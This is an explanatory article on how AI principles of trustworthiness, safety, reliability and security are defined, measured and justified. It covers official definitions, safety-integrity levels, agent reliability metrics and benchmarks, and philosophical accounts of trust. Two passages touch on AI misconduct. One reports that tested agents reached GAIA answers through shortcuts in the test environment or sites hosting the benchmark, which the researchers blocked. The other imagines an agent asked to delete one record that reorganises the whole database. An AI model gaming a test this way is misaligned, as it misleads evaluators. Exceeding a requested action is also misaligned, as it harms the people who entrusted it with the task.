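# Defining and justifying the principles that AI be trustworthy, safe, reliable and secure

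## What the principles say and what it takes to define them

Principles for artificial intelligence (AI) are general demands on AI systems and the people who build them, stated without a test for meeting them. Since 2019 governments, standards bodies and companies have issued many such principles, which often say that AI should be trustworthy, safe, reliable and secure. Few would argue otherwise, but engineers, philosophers, social scientists and lawyers dispute whether anyone can turn these four words into requirements that somebody else could check. Critics also ask whether the usual reason for the principles, that AI is a powerful technology, supports them or only restates them.

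### The documents and their revisions

On 8 April 2019 the European Commission's advisory panel, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, presented *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (European Commission, 2019), after a consultation on the draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The guidelines use "trustworthy" as an umbrella term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Each of these properties is necessary but not sufficient, according to the abstract in the AI Standards Hub's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. The guidelines also set seven requirements, which *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) lists as human oversight and agency, safety and technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal well-being, and accountability. The group added an assessment list to help people verify each requirement, as ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*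 notes. Ferrario and Hatherley, writing in June 2026, still work from the 2019 guidelines, but the EU's AI Act now turns them into binding duties for high-risk systems.

Six weeks after the guidelines, on 22 May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. One of the five principles in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is on "robustness, security and safety". It requires that AI systems "function appropriately" and pose no "unreasonable" safety or security risks in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. The Recommendation is not legally binding. OECD's *Evolving with innovation* presents this as a strength because governments can adapt the principles to their own circumstances. It reports that 47 jurisdictions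 had endorsed them by the 2024 update.

The OECD has revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers systems that generate content. In May 2024 it added, among other things, that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing "undue harm". Neither revision included a numerical threshold or a test for what counts as "unreasonable" or "undue".

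The most detailed of the documents is American. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards, released a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI on 26 January 2023. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* gives seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- validity and reliability
- safety
- security and resilience
- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability
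- protection of privacy
- fairness, with harmful bias kept under control

NIST treats the first item as the base for the others. It also warns that the characteristics can conflict, as when a technique that protects privacy reduces accuracy, and that working on them one at a time will not make a system trustworthy.

The page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* carries a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised". Part of the background, according to the online edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), is that in July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction does not affect the definitions of reliability, safety or security, and NIST had released no new version by early December 2026. It has already changed some of the surrounding vocabulary, however. The agency's general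 page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), though the framework it links to keeps its old name, and in November NIST (2026) published a draft terminology of attacks on "SI systems", open for comment until 18 December.

The United Nations came last, on 21 March 2024, when the General Assembly adopted without a vote a US-proposed resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The resolution is not binding and does not cover military AI. It explains the three adjectives mainly by adding others, such as reliable, explainable, ethical and inclusive, so a reader who wants to know what "safe" requires has to look to the standards bodies.

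### The official definitions

Two of those bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish jointly. Their technical specification TS 5723, from 2022, is a vocabulary of trustworthiness, and NIST takes several definitions from it. Their Guide 51 is an older and more general guide to writing about safety in standards for any kind of product.

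| Word | Where the definition stands | Definition | What the user must still fill in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | ISO/IEC TS 5723 | The ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way | Whose expectations, and how to verify them |
| Safety | ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Freedom from risk that is not tolerable | How much risk is tolerable |
| Safety | ISO/IEC TS 5723, as quoted by NIST | Not leading, "under defined conditions", to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment | Which conditions, and what counts as endangering |
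| Reliability | ISO/IEC TS 5723, as quoted by NIST | Performing as required, "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions" | What is required, for how long, under which conditions |
| Security | NIST | Maintaining confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use | Who is authorised, and which attacks the mechanisms must withstand |

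In the security definition, confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data, integrity means that nobody can tamper with it, and availability means that users can access the system when they need it.

The two definitions of safety differ in whether they allow for some risk. Under Guide 51, a product is safe once the remaining risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, is low enough for people to accept in the circumstances. The TS 5723 definition has no such allowance. Read literally, it makes a system unsafe if the system endangers somebody's property once in a million uses under the conditions its makers defined, though the same system may well be safe under Guide 51. NIST quotes the stricter TS 5723 wording, but elsewhere it reasons as Guide 51 does, holding that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive because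 no one can prevent every failure.

Trustworthiness, in the sense of TS 5723, differs from the other principles because it depends on what stakeholders expect. Reliability and security are defined by what a system does, but an unchanged system can become less trustworthy if its stakeholders come to expect more.

### How policymakers and researchers use the words

A standard's definition of a term matters little if policymakers and the people who build systems use the term differently. Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024), in *Trust Issues*, compared how policy documents and research papers use such terms. They annotated ten national policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States by hand. They also searched about 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 and found 322,209 whose title or abstract contained at least one term from a list based on NIST's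 framework. They then manually reviewed the 50 most cited papers of 2021 for each of thirteen terms, 650 in all, to check whether each paper used the term in NIST's sense.

The policy documents and the papers stressed different things. Six terms appeared consistently in the policy documents: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The most common terms in the papers were reliability, robustness, safety, security and bias. In 2021, reliability appeared in 14,812 papers and accountability in 276.

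The hand review also found that many papers used these terms differently from NIST. Slightly more than half of the papers on reliability used the word as NIST does, while about a third were about using AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. About half of the papers on safety were in line with NIST, and the rest used AI to make construction, medicine or manufacturing safer. The papers on security matched NIST's usage least. Most of them applied AI to security research, such as defending computer networks, and eight of the 50 mentioned security only in passing, as in "food security".

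Toney-Wails and colleagues conclude that the two communities' definitions differ, but not so much that they could not be aligned. The evidence supports this only in part. Counting words in titles and abstracts measures attention rather than meaning, and a researcher can work on accountability without using the word. The comparison is also uneven, because the policy terms came from the annotation while the research terms came from NIST's list. Safety and reliability are missing from the annotated themes, even though the study describes the Australian framework as aiming for AI that is "safe, secure, and reliable". The papers also end in 2021, before chatbots built on large language models came into general use. The finding that "safe AI" and "AI for safety" mean largely different things despite the shared keyword holds up better, because it rests on people reading the papers.

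### From a definition to a requirement

Even if both communities adopted the same glossary, they could still disagree about whether a given system is safe, because two people can accept the same definition of a word and check for it in different ways. An operational definition removes this source of disagreement by specifying the procedure for finding out whether, or how far, a thing has a property. The physicist Percy Bridgman made the idea famous in 1927 with the example of length, which he defined by the operations people carry out to measure it. Similarly, calling a rope "strong" is vague, but if its strength is defined as the load at which a sample breaks on a test rig, two people with the same rig should get about the same figure.

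*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a well-known definition from AI research that follows this pattern. In the definition, which computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave in 1997, a program learns from experience *E* if that experience improves its performance on some class of tasks *T*, as measured by *P*. Mitchell leaves *P* open, so anyone applying the definition must choose a measure, and others can then check whether the program learns. Similarly, the definition of reliability in the table becomes operational when someone states the required performance, the time interval, the conditions and how to count failures.

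An operational definition is still less than a requirement. The breaking load of a rope does not settle whether the rope is good enough, or why anyone should insist that it be. A usable requirement has to supply four things:

1. the property meant
2. a procedure that measures it
3. a threshold, the level at which a system counts as acceptable
4. a reason for demanding that level

The principles of 2019 to 2024 name a property and give a general reason for it. The OECD, for example, points to the "pervasive, far-reaching and global implications" of AI and argues that trustworthiness is a key factor in whether people adopt it. NIST also defines the property, using borrowed definitions, but deliberately leaves the choice of metrics and "precise threshold values" to human judgment. Nor does it prescribe a risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organisation should be ready to bear. It argues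 that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness across different uses, and that acceptable risk depends heavily on the use. Where no established guideline exists, the organisation should set a "reasonable" tolerance for itself.

### A worked example: the refund agent

Suppose an online shop puts an agent built on a language model in charge of customer messages. The agent can refund customers and delete their records from the shop's database without asking a person. The owner tells the supplier that the agent must be safe, and the supplier agrees, but this settles little because they haven't defined "safe".

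The parties first have to say which of the agent's possible failures count as unsafe. The agent might refund someone who is owed nothing, refuse a refund to a customer who deserves one, delete the wrong person's record, or delete the right record at an impostor's request. The definition NIST quotes covers danger to life, health, property and the environment. The shop's money is property, but it is less clear that a customer's order history is, and the impostor may belong under security instead. The parties also have to say what they are judging. An agent that deletes records causes an inconvenience in a shop with nightly backups but a permanent loss in a shop without them, so "safe" may describe the whole arrangement better than the software.

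The next step is to choose a test procedure. The supplier could replay 5,000 of last year's messages and count the wrong actions. It could also hire people to trick the agent, or let the agent run for a month with a clerk checking every decision. These tests can easily give different results, because last year's customers were writing to a human clerk and had no reason to try phrases that fool a language model. NIST asks that accuracy tests use data representative of the expected conditions of use. It also cautions that laboratory results may differ from the risks that emerge in operation, but neither piece of advice determines which test to use.

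Now suppose the parties settle on a test, and it shows one wrong refund in 200 messages and one wrong deletion in 100,000. At 2,000 messages a day and 40 dollars a refund, the shop loses about 400 dollars a day and one customer record every fifty days. Someone must still decide whether that is safe, because the measurements don't determine a threshold. The owner may accept the wrong refunds as a cost of doing business but refuse to accept even one lost record, or may ask how often the human clerks made the same mistakes. NIST recommends this kind of human baseline for systems that replace human work, but adds that it is hard to construct because AI systems carry out tasks differently from people.

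The reason determines the property, and with it the test and threshold, although it looks like the easiest of the four to supply. If the owner demands safety to protect the shop's income, wrong refunds are the central failure, and a deleted record that a backup restores hardly counts. If the aim is to protect customers, a wrongful deletion or refusal harms them directly, while an undeserved refund does not.

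A justification can also fail because it is circular, meaning that it uses its conclusion, or something that depends on the conclusion, as a reason for that conclusion. If a stranger asks for a loan, offers a friend's word as proof of honesty, and then vouches for the friend, the lender has learned nothing about either of them. The shop owner would be in the same position if the supplier said the agent must be safe because it is a "high-risk system", and then defined a high-risk system as one that must be safe. The supplier could avoid the circle by saying that the agent can pay out money and erase records, since anyone can confirm both facts without first agreeing that the agent ought to be safe.

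## The engineers' case for measuring each property

For decades, safety engineers have treated aircraft, reactors and chemical plants the way the shop owner and the supplier had to treat the refund agent. They settle what a system is for and where it will run, list the ways it can fail, set a tolerable rate for each kind of failure, and gather evidence that the system stays below those rates. In their view, "safe" and "reliable" seem vaguer for AI than for a valve only because people apply the words to AI without first specifying its use.

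### Numbers for a fixed use

Engineers grade protective equipment, such as a valve that must shut off the gas when pressure in a plant rises, by Safety Integrity Level (SIL). IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets four levels according to how often the equipment may fail when a dangerous situation calls for it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, give the scale:

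| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The last column is the inverse of the middle one. If a valve fails once in every 10,000 demands, then 10,000 dangerous pressure rises lead to one accident instead of 10,000.

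*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound for level 4 as less than 1 in 100,000. The table above agrees instead with IEC 61508, where level 4 runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, so a valve that fails once in 20,000 demands qualifies. For equipment that works continuously, the standard has a separate scale in failures per hour, on which level 4 runs from one dangerous failure in a billion hours to one in 100 million.

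Aviation has a similar target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues, who cite the US Federal Aviation Administration. Certification sorts hazards into minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, and sets a lower maximum probability for worse hazards, so the limit is stricter for a failed flight control than for a failed reading lamp.

All these figures are meaningful only for a specific use. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and that nobody has a test for a "generic" vehicle. They argue that the same holds for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. Evaluating whether such a model is safe in general is intractable, and a good score on puzzles is no evidence that the model can help select military targets.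 They also reject average human performance as a threshold for safety-critical uses, because AI systems fail differently from humans and in ways that are harder to foresee. NIST, by contrast, recommends a human baseline.

In their September review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that any claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, an "operational envelope" (the users, inputs, tools and conditions it covers) and documented evidence. Their worked example uses reports from self-driving cars on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. It defines a failure as a disengagement, when the car left autonomous mode.

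| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in the rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (not distinguishable from zero) |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because it drove about 2.7 million miles, compared with Zoox's 100,000. Waymo's small monthly improvement looked close to a real trend until Pan and colleagues accounted for its disengagements varying more from month to month than chance would predict. In such cases, they advise continuing to monitor rather than reporting progress. They acknowledge that a disengagement isn't a crash, and that the count leaves out dangerous behavior when nobody takes over.

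The example shows that the method works on a system that learned its behaviour from data, as long as someone records the miles. Hardly anyone keeps an equivalent record for AI agents. Registries of agent incidents describe what went wrong but not how many tasks the agents carried out, so Pan and colleagues use them to classify causes but not to calculate rates.

### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

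Without field records, researchers can test agents in the laboratory instead. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University published the most developed attempt in February 2026 and later revised it for a machine learning conference. They surveyed standards from aviation, nuclear power, cars, railways and process control, and found four concerns that recur under different names. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way on repeated runs, robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change, and predictability is whether it can detect when it is likely to fail. They define safety narrowly, as how bad the consequences are when the system fails. They do not cover deliberate attacks.

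They then define twelve metrics, each between 0 and 1, with higher scores being better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps one must edit to turn one run's sequence into another's |
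| Consistency | Resources | e^(−*v*), where *v* is the average relative spread in cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Prompts | The same ratio when the instructions are in different words |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
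| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is confidence and *y* is 1 for success, 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the tasks in which it breaks one |

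The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. In a comment to NIST, Princeton University researchers proposed this method as a way to measure reliability, which NIST treats as a foundation in its framework.

### The formulas applied to the refund agent

The formula for outcome consistency starts from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's probability of success. The variance is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)².

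Suppose the refund agent handles damaged goods correctly 90% of the time, late deliveries 50% of the time, and refunds on gift cards never. The consistency scores for these three kinds of request are 0.64, 0 and 1, which average 0.55. Gift cards get a perfect score because the metric is meant to separate consistency from success, and an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The shop can send every gift-card request to a clerk. Nobody knows in advance which late-delivery requests the agent will get wrong, so to avoid those errors the shop would have to send all of them to a clerk, including the half the agent would get right.

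The metrics are less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues suggest. Two agents with 60% accuracy can differ widely in consistency. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores 0.04. But once an agent succeeds on a task more than half the time, any further gain in accuracy on that task also raises its consistency score, which reaches 0.96 at a success rate of 99%.

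Robustness is the agent's accuracy on reworded requests divided by its accuracy on requests in their usual wording. If the agent gets 80% right in the usual wording and 72% when customers phrase them differently, it scores 0.9, and so does an agent that drops from 40% to 36%. Predictability is measured from the agent's confidence reports. Suppose it reports 90% confidence in every decision and is right 80% of the time. Its calibration score is 0.9, because the gap is ten points, and its Brier score is 0.83, on a scale where 1 is best. Both scores are fairly high, but the confidence reports are useless for choosing which refunds a clerk should check, because they are all the same. The scheme therefore includes a separate metric for discrimination.

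The safety score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity. If the refund agent breaks a rule in 2% of tasks and the average severity is 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. At 2,000 messages a day, the agent would break a rule 40 times a day despite a score that looks almost perfect.

Rabanser and colleagues keep this number out of the overall average for that reason. If the agent scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, its overall reliability is 0.80. Averaging in the 0.99 for safety would raise that to 0.85, despite forty violations a day. They want users to treat safety as a hard constraint instead, arguing that rare disasters are what matter and that an average hides them. But their safety score is also an average, so the same objection applies to it. An agent that does the worst possible damage in 1% of tasks gets 0.99, the same score as one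 that makes minor mistakes in 4%. Anyone who uses the scheme to set a hard limit needs to check the number of severe violations as well as the score.

Some users won't want a high score on every dimension. People who use a model to brainstorm want different answers each time, and an agent that varies its route to a solution may cope better with obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can drop or reweight a dimension to suit the application. This fits the engineers' general position that the use comes first, but it also means that the overall score has no meaning apart from a particular use. It is for social scientists to judge whether such an average measures anything that should be called "reliability".

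### Results for 15 models

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

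Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded its instructions, sometimes with typos and abbreviations, made a fifth of its tool calls fail, and changed the format of its data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to judge from the transcripts which rules the agent had broken and how badly.

In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy averaged over both benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate of the 15 agents has the fifth-highest outcome consistency (0.80), which is the gift-card effect in real data. Another agent solves 27.6% of tasks but scores higher on reliability (0.76) than one that solves 52.8% (0.73), so a buyer who saw only the reliability scores would be badly misled about which agent solves more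 tasks.

The headline finding is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy, but the evidence is mixed. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* report results on airline tasks for two OpenAI models released about four months apart. Accuracy rose from 60.3% to 79.5%, and reliability from 0.81 to 0.89. Reliability started closer to its maximum, so it had less room to improve. Relative to the room each had, the gains were similar, at 48% for accuracy and 41% for reliability. Results on GAIA support the finding better. Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable.

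GPT-5.5 also illustrates why engineers insist on specifying what a system will be used for. Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model lists its consistency as 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA. A buyer could not have learned what to expect on either from a single figure for the model.

Most agents coped well with technical faults, scoring near 1, but their average scores for handling rewording ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a server error seems a bigger disturbance than a rephrased sentence. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models were clearly better at estimating how often they succeed (calibration). Their ability to pick out their failures (discrimination) improved on the airline tasks,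 where GPT-5.5 reached 0.72 against 0.57 for GPT-5.2 (0.5 is chance), but stagnated or got worse on GAIA.

On safety, newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a charge or refund. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of airline tasks. This is probably the most useful number in the study for a shop that wants an agent to issue refunds, although it comes from only 26 tasks and an automated judge.

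Rabanser and colleagues argue that measuring each property still matters because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, where two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. They accept that it would not matter for a perfect model, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. The newest model they tested dates from May 2026, so their results don't show how much closer to perfect later models have come.

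The study also shows how easily a measurement can go wrong, and how publishing the formula helps readers catch errors. In the first version, the formula for outcome consistency gave 0 to every task on which the five runs did not all agree. Four outside readers noticed the error. Under the corrected formula, a task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a summary of the first version, had reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. The current averages run from 0.55 to 0.87, partly because of the correction and partly because the researchers added newer models. The researchers also found that agents could get the GAIA answers in several ways, such as opening a file in the test environment or visiting websites that host the benchmark, and they blocked these routes before the final tests.

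### The cost of proof

After engineers choose a metric and a threshold, they must still show that the system meets the threshold, and for rare failures this step takes the most work. The rule of three gives the number of failure-free trials they need. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, *n* trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A tester who has seen no failures in *n* trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

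A tester needs 30,000 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below one in 10,000, the ceiling for SIL 4. The shop handles that many messages in 15 days, so the test is feasible if a clerk can check every decision. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

A low rate of wrong deletions is harder to demonstrate. If the supplier replays 5,000 old messages and sees no wrong deletion, it can conclude from the rule of three only that the rate is below one in 1,667, which could still mean more than one lost record a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 messages without a wrong deletion, or 150 days of the shop's traffic. An agent that handled all 26 tasks in the airline benchmark without a failure would have shown a failure rate below about 11%, which isn't quite low enough for SIL 1.

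Under the rule of three, demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure. A single system would have to run for about 342,000 years, and 10,000 aircraft flying continuously would need about 34 years. Nobody demonstrates the aviation target by testing alone, so engineers calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, which are high enough to measure. If three backups each fail once in 1,000 hours, and fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

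The shop could use the same method. Suppose tests show that the agent attempts a wrong deletion in fewer than one message in 1,000, and that a separate check misses fewer than one wrong deletion in 1,000. Wrong deletions would then happen less than once in a million messages. Each test takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, whereas testing the combination directly would take 3 million.

The multiplication is valid only if the agent and the check fail independently, and with AI they often don't. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and warn against multiplying their reliabilities. A message that misleads the agent may well mislead a check that runs on the same model. A better second layer would be a fixed rule that blocks any deletion without a code from the customer's phone, because clever wording has no effect on it. The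 calculation also assumes that failures happen by chance, which isn't true when an attacker is looking for them.

### How practitioners establish trust

Because proof is so expensive, companies that build critical systems use a mixture of methods. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields such as telecommunications, defence, cars, aviation and banking. The interviewees largely agreed on what "trustworthy" means: the system does what it should, does it consistently, and does nothing it shouldn't. This is close to the engineers' definition of reliability, plus a ban on side effects, and quite far from the official definition of trustworthiness as meeting stakeholders' expectations.

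They disagreed about how to establish it. Bosch and colleagues distinguish four approaches:

- **operational:** watch the results in use and correct the system
- **engineering:** analyse risks at the design stage and test in steps
- **statistical:** accept that outputs vary, and require them to stay within a margin of error
- **containment-based:** limit what the AI can reach or do

Many organisations combine several of these methods. Watching results works for an airline's crew planning, where staff soon complain about a bad schedule, but it works poorly when a failure goes unnoticed or the first one is a disaster. A defence architect who took the statistical approach argued that success "is no longer digital, on or off", and would let an agent try a hundred times as long as it soon arrives at an acceptable answer. Repeated attempts suit searching for a good plan, where someone can reject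 the bad ones, but not deleting records, where the first bad attempt does the damage.

One interviewee, a software architect, works on driver assistance, where the target is one failure in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, a direct test would take 300 million hours without a failure. The architect accepts the engineering approach and works to its targets, but told the researchers that the field lacks the tools and methods to make a case for such systems, except for very limited uses: "We don't have trustworthiness at all". The 18 interviewees were not a representative sample, so the study does not establish how common this view is, but it does show that engineers can have a numerical target without being able to show that they have met it.

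### Objections and the engineers' replies

The usual objection to measuring each property is that a general-purpose model has no fixed use, whereas a valve has one job. Rabanser and colleagues concede much of this. The standard definition of reliability presupposes a clear notion of failure, a known pattern of demands and fixed operating conditions, and they argue that AI agents currently lack all three. An agent may reach the right result by unsafe steps, or encounter web pages and tools that nobody listed in advance. They therefore present their metrics as a working substitute for comparing agents now, while the field develops the formal theory and methods. After comments from reviewers, they considered changing the paper's title to make clear that it is about measuring reliability rather than defining it.

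The engineers reply that the thing to assess is the deployed system, not the model. The model inside the refund agent may write poems for the supplier's other customers, but the shop only needs to know about refunds and deletions, and for those it can list the failures and sample the demands. This seems right for the refund agent and for most products with a definite job. But people use a general assistant for anything they like, so engineers can measure it for particular uses but cannot certify it as a whole, and Khlaaf and Myers West would say that nobody else can either. "AI must be safe" therefore has no numerical form until someone names the use, and this leaves open who sets the target for that use.

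Critics also point out that suppliers keep changing their models, so the system in use next month may not be the one that passed the test. Pan and colleagues treat any change to a model, prompt, tool or policy as a repair. Engineers routinely handle repairs by recording the change, retesting whatever it affects, and comparing failure rates before and after. A consultant on underwater vehicles told Bosch and colleagues about engineers who had extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. The 5-million-dollar machine went off course after its third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop.

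The principle is sound, but the rule of three shows how long it can take to apply. If it takes 150 days of traffic to show that wrong deletions are rarer than one in 100,000, and the supplier updates the model every two months, the evidence will always describe a model no longer in use. The shop could refuse updates, or rely on a check that doesn't change when the model does. Pan and colleagues also recommend accelerated testing, which concentrates on the conditions most likely to cause failures, such as corrupted data or broken tools. It finds weaknesses faster, but converting its results into a failure rate for ordinary use requires knowing how often those conditions occur. The driver-assistance architect planned to gather evidence across the next four or five software releases instead of trying to verify each one separately. Systems that modify themselves make the problem worse, so Pan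 and colleagues want a person to confirm every consequential modification.

Another complaint is that the safety score depends on hand-chosen severity weights. Rabanser and colleagues give violations a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, based on GPT-4o's severity rating from 0 to 10. The instructions to GPT-4o list exposing personal data as an example of "high" severity, rated 6 to 8, but the formula treats ratings between 5.5 and 8 as "medium", with a weight of 0.5. A leak of customer data therefore counts as much as two minor errors, and destroying a database as much as four, which few shop owners would accept.

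Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such choices are subjective and that a language model is a fallible judge, and they plan to have people validate the safety metrics. Engineers can add that aviation also relies on judgment to sort hazards into four classes, and that the sorting is useful because it is public and stays the same from one aircraft to the next. But aviation sets a separate limit for each class, so no number of working reading lamps can make up for a failed flight control. The shop can likewise replace the weights with separate limits, one for wrong refunds and a far lower one for lost records.

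## The philosophers' dispute over trusting machines

Suppose the refund agent stays within every limit that the shop has set for wrong refunds and lost records. The practitioners whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed would call it trustworthy, because it does what it should and nothing it shouldn't. Many philosophers would call it merely reliable, because they think only people, or groups of people, can deserve trust. Other philosophers think the word "trustworthy" suits machines well enough, provided we don't model trust on friendship. The choice between these views affects what to measure, and whether to look for it in the machine, its developer or the institution that uses it.

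### Trust and reliance

Most of the sceptics start from a distinction that the moral philosopher Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). On Baier's account, trusting people means relying on their good will toward you, while merely relying on them means counting on something else, such as their habits, fear or self-interest. Trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them.

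People often rely on someone and trust them at the same time. After someone has poisoned food in a local shop, customers may rely on the shopkeeper's concern for profit to make him guard the shelves, and also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this costs him nothing. Baier therefore describes trust as accepting that another person could harm you through ill will or indifference, but not expecting them to.

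Good will alone does not make someone trustworthy. Baier treats trust as a relation in which one person puts something in another's care, usually with some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant well. An AI agent that was asked to delete one record and reorganised the whole database would have overstepped in the same way.

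Later philosophers often shortened Baier's test to betrayal alone. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that this ignores the words "or at least let down", which cover the many small breaches that nobody would call treachery. Under this objection, more cases count as trust, but reliance on machines doesn't obviously become one of them, since Kant didn't let his neighbours down either.

Discretion is also hard to reconcile with the official definition of trustworthiness, which requires meeting expectations "in a verifiable way". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who monitor and constrain others, and so never let them prove themselves, may rely on them but do not trust them. A clerk who checks every decision the agent makes doesn't need to trust it. Trust and verification are compatible only if different people do the trusting and the checking, as when an auditor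 tests the agent so that customers don't have to.

### The case against "trustworthy AI"

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group, attacked the group's guidelines in the week they appeared. In a commentary excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger calls the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Metzinger also saw the phrase as cover for an investment strategy, but the conceptual claim doesn't depend on that. The distinction matters in practice because, Metzinger argues, an untrustworthy company or government that has good, robust AI can behave unethically more effectively.

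Ryan (2020) gives a much fuller argument in *In AI We Trust*, which sorts philosophical theories of trust into three families. On the rational account, trust is a prediction that someone will do as you hope, whatever their motive. Baier's affective account adds an expectation of good will. On the normative account, you expect people to do something because they ought to, and they are answerable if they don't. Ryan then breaks "A trusts B to do X" into conditions and asks which of them AI can meet.

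| Condition | Accounts that require it | Can AI meet it, according to Ryan? |
|---|---|---|
| A is confident that B will do X | All three | Yes |
| A believes that B is competent to do X | All three | Yes |
| A is vulnerable to what B does | All three | Yes |
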